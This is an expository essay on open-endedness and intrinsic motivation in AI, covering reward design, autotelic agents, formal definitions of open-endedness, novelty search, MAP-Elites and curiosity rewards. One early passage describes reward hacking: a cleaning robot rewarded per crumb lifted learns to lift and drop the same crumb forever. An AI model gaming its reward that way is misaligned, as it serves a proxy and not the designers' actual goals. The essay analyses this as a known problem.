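# Open-endedness and intrinsic motivation: can AI agents do without tasks set by a designer?

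## What it means for a designer to specify a task

Open-endedness is a research topic in artificial intelligence and in artificial life, the field that recreates lifelike processes such as evolution in software. Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples. Intrinsic motivation is a related topic that comes from psychology. Researchers in that area reward a learning program for something in its own experience, such as surprise or improvement, whether or not it succeeds at any task.

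*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of "open-ended" machines to a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader. Reader reasoned that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so nobody could prove a machine intelligent by testing it on every one. Artificial-life researchers later adopted the term because most of their simulated evolution ended in a fixed point or a cycle. From about 2000, roboticists used it for machines that would keep learning tasks their programmers didn't know of when they wrote the program.

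These researchers all object to the usual way of training an agent because a person must first specify the task.

### How a reward fixes a task

The ordinary way is reinforcement learning: learning by trial and error from a numerical score. An agent (the program that learns) acts in an environment (whatever it interacts with). At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less:

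$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor no greater than 1.

A cleaning robot starts on square 3 of a corridor of seven squares. A charger stands on square 1, two steps to the left, and a crumb lies on square 7, four steps to the right. The run ends when the robot reaches either of them. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for each and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward on the second step is then worth 0.9, and a reward on the fourth step is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, so the best policy is to go left and charge. If the designer raises the reward for the crumb to 2, the trip to the right is worth about 1.46, and the best policy is to go right and clean. Changing one reward has changed the robot's task, although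 the corridor, the robot and the learning algorithm are the same.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) accordingly says that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. But the reward fixes the task only within a world that somebody has already laid out. If the designer had left both rewards at 1 and moved the crumb to square 4, the robot would also have gone right. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on getting language models to write reward functions, therefore goes a little too far when it says that the reward entirely determines the behaviour the agent learns because it is the only task-specific part of the objective.

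Writing the right reward is also hard. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every crumb lifted, and the robot can put crumbs down. The best policy is then to lift and drop the same crumb forever. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this problem. The designer has true preferences $r^*$, which are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that only approximates them. This is one reason to want to do without hand-written tasks. Another, given by Sigaud and colleagues, is that an engineer has to anticipate the situations an agent will meet, and the agent is helpless in the ones the engineer missed.

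A computer can write the reward function $R$, but in *MLREF* a person then writes a fitness function $F$, which scores how well the trained policy does the task. Given an environment, a space of candidate reward functions, and a learning algorithm, the search returns the reward function whose trained policy gets the highest $F$. A designer-specified task is a goal, with a way of scoring success, that people write before training starts. This definition applies whether the score is in the reward function or in the fitness function used to choose it.

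### The bitter lesson, and whether it extends to tasks

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a well-known essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, argues for removing human input from AI. Sutton contends that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. In chess, a program using massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go some 20 years later. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, and deep networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and shapes in computer vision. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then plateaus. He recommends building in only the methods by which an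 agent can find things out for itself.

Each of these examples concerns how a task was solved, and the task itself stayed the same. The 1997 chess program still had to win under the rules of chess, and the statistical speech recognisers still had to recognise speech. Even if learned solutions outperform hand-designed ones, the lesson leaves open whether AI agents can also do without hand-designed tasks.

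One can argue by analogy with chess programs that agents can do without tasks set by a designer. A list of tasks is also a piece of human knowledge, about what is worth learning, and it may plateau as hand-written chess programs did. But the analogy is incomplete, because the task of winning at chess supplied a shared measure by which learned programs beat hand-written ones. Without a given task, it is no longer obvious what it would mean for a learned task to beat a hand-written one, or who could judge.

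### Intrinsic reward and goals of one's own

The oldest proposal for doing without the task is to change where the reward comes from. An extrinsic reward is a score for reaching an outcome that someone outside the agent has chosen, such as finding the crumb. An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own experience, whatever the outcome. If the corridor robot tries to predict what it will see next, and its reward is its prediction error, it will go where its predictions are bad, whether or not the crumb is there.

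Psychologists had seen this kind of behaviour in animals. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) recounts a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise let rats run in a figure-eight track. The loops had different stripes, so a moving rat's view stayed nearly constant in one and changed in the other. Rats that at first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, while rats that began with the complex loop rarely switched.

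The learning algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, Barto notes, because reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given. Barto also warns against classing rewards as intrinsic or extrinsic by whether they come from inside or outside the body. In the theory, the "agent" is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Everything else counts as environment, including the machinery that produces the reward signal, so all reward signals arise inside the organism, even the one that follows a pat on the head. Curiosity also usually needs some outside object. Barto therefore proposes a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. For most artificial agents, one can still tell the two apart by reading the reward formula to see what the score depends on. A person writes that formula whether it is "reward equals 2 for the crumb" or "reward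 equals prediction error", but in the second case the designer is choosing a motive rather than an outcome.

An agent with an intrinsic reward need not have goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of intrinsic motivation. Knowledge-based motivation rewards the agent for surprise, novelty or better predictions, and researchers often add it to an ordinary task as a bonus. In a maze where the task rewards only reaching the exit, a curious agent will search more thoroughly and find the exit sooner, but the designer still chose the exit as the goal. Competence-based motivation rewards the agent for achieving goals that it has generated. Colas and colleagues call such an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", because it generates, selects and pursues its own goals. In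 the same maze, it might decide to reach the north-east corner, practise until it can, and then pick somewhere harder to reach.

A goal can be defined as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a corner the agent should reach, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it, for instance one that returns 1 if the agent is within ten centimetres of the corner and 0 otherwise. In the standard version of learning with many goals, engineers write both parts in advance. An autotelic agent has to come up with both itself, in an environment that provides no score. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a reward-free problem.

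How much freedom an agent gains from setting its own goals depends on the space the goals come from. If every goal is a pair of coordinates, an agent in a maze can choose to reach any location but can never choose to turn on a light. Sigaud and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that draw all their goals from one fixed space from agents that also generate new goal spaces. They note that setting one's own goals doesn't guarantee open-endedness, since an agent may keep drawing from the same limited set. They also describe "teachable" agents, which generate goals but let other agents influence the process through demonstrations, instructions or feedback. Teachable agents probably resemble children more than fully autonomous agents do, but they also let people influence the choice of goals again.

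### Five places where human input enters

Deleting the reward function, then, does not delete the people. Their choices can reach a learning system at five points.

1. The world. Someone decides what there is to find. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, but on a board and under rules that people invented.

2. The agent's body and senses. A robot without a colour camera cannot set itself the goal of sorting blocks by colour. In the formal description of a reinforcement-learning problem, these choices are the set of possible observations and the set of possible actions, and in nearly all work the designer fixes both before training.

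3. The behaviour description, meaning the features by which two behaviours are compared. If a designer describes a robot's behaviour by where it ends up, a robot that walks to the door and a robot that crawls to the door have done the same thing. Describe it by the movement of the legs and they have done different things.

4. The selection criterion, the rule for what to reinforce, keep or copy. Rewards belong here, extrinsic and intrinsic alike. So do rules that favour unfamiliar behaviour, and simple pass marks such as "keep any robot that stays upright".

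5. The evaluation of results. Sigaud and colleagues describe a test by Cartoni and Baldassarre in which an agent first spends a very long phase in an environment with no rewards, goals or other guidance. Then the experimenters examine it on a set of tasks representative of that environment. Nobody gave the agent a task during training, and the tasks come back in the exam.

A designer's choices constrain an agent to very different degrees. A reward for one outcome determines its behaviour almost completely, while a large world only limits what it can do. Evaluation takes place after the agent has learned, but researchers who change a system's settings because they dislike the results of several runs are using the evaluation to select among designs.

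Agents built on language models make it harder to track what a designer has specified, because they contain so much human material before anyone chooses a world or a reward. Some of it comes from the prompt. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world populated by language-model agents, the default instruction told each agent that it had "no set goal" and was free to choose, then suggested that it explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or uncover the world's hidden mechanics. The agent receives these suggestions as part of what it observes. The researchers also ran a version with no motivational text. More of the human material comes from training. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents running continuously with no external task fell into one of three patterns: building projects systematically, investigating their own workings, or philosophising. The models'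 training on human text is an obvious candidate explanation for these patterns, although the observation alone cannot confirm it.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows how designers can withhold input at one stage of an experiment and provide it at another. The experimenters do not ask their language-model agents to invent tasks, create or play. They watch whether the agents do so anyway, in a world that did not exist when the models were trained. The experimenters then supply held-out goals and test the agents on them to find out whether the activity helped.

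### Defining open-endedness

If people can be involved at so many points, a definition of open-endedness that does not depend on them would be useful. Each definition proposed so far still relies on people somewhere.

Sigaud and colleagues offered a deliberately minimal definition in 2023. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which the process generates a token that is new from this observer's perspective. A token can be anything, such as an organism, a goal or a behaviour. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens, but counting does that too. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on, meets the definition for any observer who regards each number as new. Sigaud and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a demanding observer might require tokens to be "interestingly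 new", but they leave open what that means.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, made "new" precise by tying it to prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, $X_1, X_2$ and so on. The observer has a statistical model that learns from the artifacts seen so far and predicts later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's loss, the penalty for error, when it has seen everything up to time $t$ and predicts the artifact at a later time $T$. The system is novel if

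$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and there is a still less predictable one further on. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \in (t, T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the observer's prediction of a fixed future artifact must improve as the observer sees more history. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Counting is not open-ended under this definition, because an observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later number perfectly, so the numbers never become less predictable. A television showing random static is not open-ended either, once the observer has learned the odds.

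Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with three observers who watch a system design the same series of aircraft. A mouse may find each design new but cannot grasp the principles behind any of them, so the system is not learnable for the mouse. A person studying aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and can use earlier ones to understand later ones, so the system is open-ended for that person. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

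The two conditions don't use the word "interesting", but the observer decides what is interesting by choosing the loss $\ell$, which determines which features of an artifact count towards prediction error. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student reading another laboratory's papers may ignore the font and look closely at a new method. A student of typography would score the same papers differently, and could reach a different conclusion about whether the laboratory is open-ended. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the loss without knowledge of the system, because otherwise it could discard the artifacts and make up better ones.

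The paper gives two replies to the objection that this makes open-endedness a matter of taste. First, the claim becomes measurable once one fixes an observer. For human observers, an experimenter can test how well people predict the system. Second, perhaps all reasonable observers would eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the short ones. The second reply is weaker because it addresses differences in how well observers predict, but not differences in what they want to predict, which is what $\ell$ expresses.

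Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches it. AdA, a DeepMind agent, can seem open-ended for a while, but its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to both of these definitions on other grounds. An agent could go on producing policies that are novel and learnable without getting any better at anything. Their alternative asks how much an agent must know in order to do well. They work with bandits, a simplified setting named after slot machines: at each step the agent chooses an action (an "arm") and receives a noisy reward, and its choice has no effect on later situations. An unknown parameter $\theta$ determines how good each action is. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward $\rho$ is

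$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the mean reward of action $A$ and $\mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$ is the mutual information between the environment and the action, that is, how much the choice of action reflects knowledge of $\theta$. So $B_\rho$ is the least information about the environment that suffices to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ steps, grows at least in proportion to $T$. Counting fails this test too. If an agent earns $n$ for saying the number $n$, it can collect any reward it likes while knowing nothing.

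A bandit with finitely many arms cannot pass this test. To act as well as possible, the agent only needs to know which arm to pull, and identifying one of $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms takes at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). With ten arms that is about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, however long the agent plays. The cap holds even when the available information is unlimited. If each arm pays a fixed real number between 0 and 1 with no noise, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but almost all of them are useless for choosing an arm. Having infinitely many arms does not help much if the arms are unrelated. After $T$ pulls the agent has tried at most $T$ of them, and the average bit-equivalent is at most $\log T$.

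The environment that passes is what Zhu and Van Roy call the insatiable linear bandit. It can be pictured as an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. An unknown switch has an average value of −1, so guessing loses reward on average, but about 16% of the switches have positive values. An oracle that turned on only the positive switches among the first $m$ would receive a reward of about $0.083m$. Because the row is endless, the agent can always gain more reward by first finding out which other switches have positive values.

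Their proof gives a lower bound on the information needed to earn that reward. Suppose the agent turns on $x$ switches on average and its choice carries $I$ nats of information. If it chose blindly, its expected reward would be $-x$, and its information can raise this by at most $\sqrt{2Ix}$. The expected reward is therefore at most $-x + \sqrt{2Ix}$, which is largest at $x = I/2$, where it equals $I/2$. Each unit of reward thus requires at least 2 nats. The oracle's numbers give an upper bound on this requirement of roughly 5.3 nats per unit when the rewards are large, so the information needed grows with the reward. The result does not depend on unlimited reward. A variant with rewards between 0 and 1 also passes, because each step closer to 1 requires more information.

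An agent must still be able to learn in such an environment, and standard methods fail. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess about all the hidden values from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true, would turn on infinitely many switches. An agent confined to the first $M$ switches is capped at $M \log 2$. Thompson sampling works when it is restricted to a window of switches that widens in proportion to the time elapsed. Someone has to supply the schedule for widening the window, which Zhu and Van Roy list among the limitations of their work. The other main limitation is that the definition covers only bandits, so it does not yet apply to environments where each move changes what the agent can do next, such as a maze or even the corridor with the crumb.

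Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an observer, and Zhu and Van Roy's requires a reward. Of the five entry points, the observer's loss function belongs to the evaluation of results, and the reward belongs to the selection criterion. Neither the observer nor the reward has to come from a human. The observer could be another program, and the bit-equivalent is calculated the same way whoever wrote the reward. But someone or something must supply them before the definitions can be applied. Nobody assigns a score in natural evolution, so it has no bit-equivalent until one decides what to count as its reward. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, evolution is open-ended only for an observer.

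## Novelty search: selecting for difference instead of success

Programmers who imitate natural evolution in software usually add a score, although nothing scores organisms in nature. They start with a population of random candidates, such as neural networks that each steer a robot, then test each one and use a fitness function to turn the result into a number. The program copies the highest-scoring candidates, making small random changes called mutations, and repeats the process for many generations. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, of the University of Central Florida, proposed keeping this procedure but removing the fitness function. Their algorithm, novelty search, breeds from the candidates that behave least like earlier ones.

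### Deception

Their reason was that a fitness function can lead the search into a dead end. Suppose a robot's goal is two metres ahead, behind a wall, and the only route round the wall starts ten metres behind the robot. If fitness is closeness to the goal at the end of the run, a robot that drives up to the wall and stays there scores very well. A mutant that turns back towards the route scores worse with every metre, so selection removes it long before any descendant could get round the wall.

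This is called deception. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get free. They call the intermediate results that a search has to pass through "stepping stones", and they criticize fitness functions for often giving these low scores.

Some earlier remedies set a series of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, but somebody has to know those tasks in advance. Others protect unusual candidates from competition to keep the population varied. Fitness still guides the search, though, and a bad enough fitness function will still mislead it.

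### How the algorithm works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, the features by which the program compares two candidates, and a way of measuring distance between descriptions. The program tests each candidate and records its behaviour. It then compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, a stored list of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in this combined set:

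$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The candidates with the highest $\rho$ reproduce, and any candidate above a threshold joins the archive.

Suppose a robot's behaviour is described by the point in a room where it ends up, in metres, and $k = 3$. The archive holds three end points, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and for simplicity the program compares new robots only with these. A new robot that stops at (1,1) is 1, 1 and 1.41 metres from them, so its novelty is about 1.14. Another stops at (5,5), which is 6.40, 6.40 and 7.07 metres away, so its novelty is about 6.63. The program breeds from the second robot. A robot's score also depends on when it appears. Once (5,5) is in the archive, another robot that stops there has a neighbour at distance zero and scores only 4.27.

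The same robots on the same routes could instead be described by how many times each one hits a wall. If the archived robots had 0, 1 and 2 collisions and both new robots had 4, each new robot is at distances 4, 3 and 2 from the archived ones. Both score 3, so the program can't rank one above the other. The large difference between them disappears because this description leaves out where they went.

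### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes, both with dead ends close to the goal. In the "medium" maze, a robot can outscore a dead end by going partway along the correct route. In the "hard" maze, the search first has to pass through areas with much lower scores. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the robots' controllers with NEAT, an existing method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections.

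The experimenters ran NEAT with three ways of choosing parents and kept the other settings the same. Fitness-based search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. Novelty search rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, measured by the squared distance between end points. The third version chose parents at random. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

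| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | – |

On the medium maze, both guided methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests, compared with 56,334 for fitness-based search. On the hard maze, fitness-based search, which rewarded robots for approaching the goal, did no better than choosing parents at random. A later passage of the paper reports four successes for fitness-based search on the hard maze, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

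The last row of the table, which is just as important, shows results for a version of the hard maze from which Lehman and Stanley removed two walls, so that robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. A robot can then be novel by stopping at another spot outside, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search almost always failed in this version, and its small lead over fitness-based search was not statistically significant. The walls of the closed maze therefore helped novelty search succeed, because they left few ways to be novel without finding a way through.

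The designers also helped in two other ways. They let the robots sense where the goal was, even when nothing rewarded the robots for going there. Lehman and Stanley explain that they chose the end point as the behaviour description because this task is about reaching a certain location. The selection rule contained no goal, but the designers had the goal in mind when they decided what would count as different.

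Novelty search also did well on a harder problem, controlling a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk. The behaviour description was the robot's position at every second. Over 50 runs, walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for those selected for distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance covered 6.8.

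Because the hard maze could be seen as designed to defeat fitness-based search, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also ran each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. The shortest routes through these mazes ranged from 10 to 100 steps. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than the alternatives did, but every method got worse as the routes got longer, and no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than about 80 steps.

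### Do ambitious goals mislead?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument from robots to science, education and art. They argue that ambitious objectives mislead because the stepping stones to a great result don't look like the result. A reviewer on GreaterWrong gives the example that someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, which became an important step towards the first computers. Stanley and Lehman's own examples include the flatworm ancestors of humans and Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures of recognisable objects from pictures that looked nothing like them.

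They also argue that a process with one fixed goal will eventually stop innovating. If the goal is deceptive, progress stalls, and if it isn't, innovation ends when the process reaches the goal. So anything that keeps innovating, such as evolution or mathematics, probably has no single goal.

The examples show that resemblance to the goal is a poor guide to what leads there, but not that ignoring the goal is a better one. We remember vacuum tubes because they led to computers, and nobody keeps a list of the curiosities that led nowhere. *Abandoning Objectives* also defines "deceptive" too broadly, as describing any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable time. That includes any sufficiently hard problem, even one where the score gives no information, so the claim that ambitious objectives deceive becomes partly true by definition.

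The random mazes are a fairer test, and they support only half of the thesis. Distance to the goal became less useful as the mazes got harder, but so did novelty. Lehman and Stanley call novelty search no panacea and suggest that trying to reach a specific, distant objective from a random start may sometimes be futile with any method.

### What novelty search does in the long run

Novelty search can find solutions without using the goal to guide selection. Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, explain this by arguing that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the set of possible behaviour descriptions.

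That is still an achievement, because nobody can sample behaviours directly. A program can only generate neural networks and see what they do, and a great many networks leave the robot in the same few places. Random selection did so badly on the hard maze because it doesn't spread these end points out, as novelty search does.

The theory also fits the results from the maze without outer walls. If the goal takes up 1% of the area a robot can reach, uniform sampling will take 100 tries on average to hit it. If the reachable area becomes a hundred times larger, it will take 10,000. Whether a sample is uniform also depends on how the robots' behavior is described. A search that spreads robots evenly over the floor won't spread them evenly over numbers of collisions.

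Two later papers suggest that novelty search does more than random sampling. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, point out that a search with an archive keeps a record of where it has been, and so should in some ways do better than uniform random search. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on three simulated problems, including the hard maze, and measured how widely and evenly each candidate's mutated offspring spread over the behaviour space. As a side effect, this spread rose and stayed high long after the search had reached the edges of the space. Candidates with such varied offspring should adapt more easily if the task changes, an advantage that a list of evenly spaced behaviours would not offer.

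Researchers also dispute whether novelty search really has no objective. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that it has two, which are to leave no large gaps in the space and to waste no archive entries on near-duplicates. In experiments with a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, the archive stopped expanding within 500 generations at every population size Wiegand tried, and after that only filled in its interior. The simplified version measured distances between candidates' genes instead of their behaviours, so it is weak evidence about the full algorithm. Lehman and Stanley reply to such objections that an objective normally specifies where a search should end up, whereas novelty favours no particular region and changes as the search proceeds. This seems right but incomplete, because novelty, though not a task specified by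 a designer, is still a selection criterion that somebody chose.

Novelty search also isn't enough for open-endedness. A room ten metres square has space for fewer than 140 end points that are all at least a metre apart. After that, every new end point is less than a metre from an earlier one, and the gaps shrink to centimetres as the search goes on. Lehman and Stanley concede that a maze search could continue indefinitely and that a human observer would find the results underwhelming. Such a search resembles the agent that sets itself the goal of counting ever higher.

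### How much depends on the behaviour description

Lehman and Stanley varied how they described each robot's behavior in the closed hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, 400 numbers in all, did no measurable harm. Neither did rounding the end point to a fairly coarse grid, although a grid of only 16 squares made the search about three times slower. But when they described each robot by its fitness, so that all end points equally far from the goal counted as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

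Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, studied how the description of behaviour affects the search. In one experiment, a candidate was a point on a 100-by-100 grid that started in one corner and had to reach the opposite corner by mutation. When the description was the point's position, novelty search needed 63,440 tests on average. Kistemaker and Whiteson then roughly halved the number of distinct behaviours by treating each square as identical to its mirror image across a diagonal. When they used the diagonal from start to goal, the average fell to 27,427, because mirrored squares were equally good places to search from. When they used the other diagonal, the goal corner counted as the same behaviour as the starting corner, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. The two mirrored descriptions are equally simple, and a designer who didn't know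 where the goal was could not tell which to use.

They also compared two ways of describing the robot's behavior in several mazes, using either its final position alone or eight positions along its route. In the hard maze, the choice made no difference. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the eight positions were highly correlated there, so the longer description added little. This would also explain why Lehman and Stanley's 400 numbers did no harm. The final position alone worked better in the medium maze but, contrary to their prediction, much worse in a star-shaped maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson could only guess that the star-shaped maze's many narrow corridors were responsible.

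A designer of a fitness function has to know how each feature of behaviour affects success. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that novelty search only requires knowing which features matter, but they conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues give a simple example of a bad description. If a maze robot's behaviour is described only by the direction it faces at the end, the robot can produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, holds that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who wrote the description.

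### Adding quality, and learning the description

Novelty search can do poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, so *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) combines novelty with a fitness objective. Quality-diversity algorithms go further and search for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from each other.

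The best known is MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few features and divides the behaviour space into cells, or niches. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with that kind of behaviour, its "elite". The program repeatedly picks an elite, mutates it, tests the result and finds the cell it belongs to. If that cell is empty or the new candidate scores higher than the current elite, the program stores the new candidate there.

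Suppose the room from the earlier example has 25 floor squares and the score is low battery use. A robot that uses a lot of battery to reach the far corner keeps its place in the map until another robot reaches the same corner using less. It never has to compete with an economical robot that stays near the door, so a stepping stone with a poor score can survive. The finished map is useful in itself, for example when a robot breaks a leg and can search its stored ways of walking for one that still works.

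MAP-Elites therefore requires the designer to supply a performance score as well as a behaviour description, while novelty search requires only the description. The description also has to be short, because each added feature multiplies the number of cells. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes a version that divides the space into irregular regions instead of a grid. This lets the designer fix the number of cells in advance, but the designer still has to pick the features.

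The other response is to let the program learn the features. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) addresses the problem that people have to tailor the space by hand, using what they already know about the system and the task. AURORA, which the roboticist Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, records a robot's raw sensor data and uses it to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the original from them. Those numbers become the behaviour description, and AURORA retrains the network as the robot discovers new behaviours.

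Nobody has to decide that end points matter, but somebody still chooses the sensors, the length of the description and what counts as a good reconstruction. If the data are camera images and the network minimises the average error per pixel, a large shadow moving across the floor may affect the description more than a small key in the robot's gripper. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues point out that a behaviour space, wherever it comes from, has to suit the kind of task people expect of the robot.

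More recently, researchers have used these ideas with language models, which rewrite computer programs instead of mutating them at random. AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, stores its programs in a database inspired partly by MAP-Elites, so it can build on varied earlier attempts. Its users supply the code that scores each program. Digital Red Queen, published by researchers at Sakana AI and MIT in January 2026, uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer. The opponents change from round to round, but the researchers chose to define the cells by how many processes a program starts and how much of the memory it reaches.

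## Curiosity: rewarding an agent for surprise or for learning

Novelty search scores a robot after its run by comparing it with other robots. Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning instead give a single agent an intrinsic reward at every step. This reward is computed from how well the agent predicts what it observes, and is meant to make it seek out unfamiliar situations while it is still learning.

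In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues trace both main versions of this reward to papers Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One version rewards the agent for prediction error, so a surprising observation brings more reward than an expected one. The other rewards learning progress, the fall in prediction error as the agent learns. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used learning progress as the basis of a motivation system for developmental robots.

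### The noisy television

Suppose the corridor robot finds two televisions. One shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step. The other shows heads and tails in a repeating pattern. Before each step the robot gives a probability for each side, and its error is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the side that comes up.

The robot's best prediction for the coin is 0.5 every time, which always gives an error of 0.25. As the robot learns the pattern, the probability it assigns to the correct side rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

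| Viewing | Coin: error | Coin: progress | Pattern: error | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the reward is prediction error, four viewings of the coin give a total of 1.00 and four viewings of the pattern give 0.54, so the robot watches the coin forever. If the reward is learning progress, the coin gives nothing and the pattern gives 0.21. After that, the pattern can add only another 0.04, so the robot has a reason to look at something else.

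Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Neither television is open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, since the coin flips are like random static and the pattern offers nothing new once the observer has learned it. Rewarding learning progress can keep an agent exploring only while its world offers new things it can learn.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. Let $h_t$ be what the agent has seen so far, $s_t$ its next observation and $\theta$ the unknown rules of the environment. If the agent predicts as well as its evidence allows, then

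$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)] = I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t,\theta).$$

The left side is the agent's expected surprise. The first term on the right is how much it expects to learn about the rules from the observation, and the second is the noise that would remain even if it knew them. Suppose the robot thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Its expected surprise at the next toss is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information about the coin and 0.50 is noise. Once it knows that the coin is fair, its expected surprise rises to 1 bit, all of it noise. A robot that seeks surprise would therefore prefer tossing a coin it knows is fair to tossing one it could still learn about.

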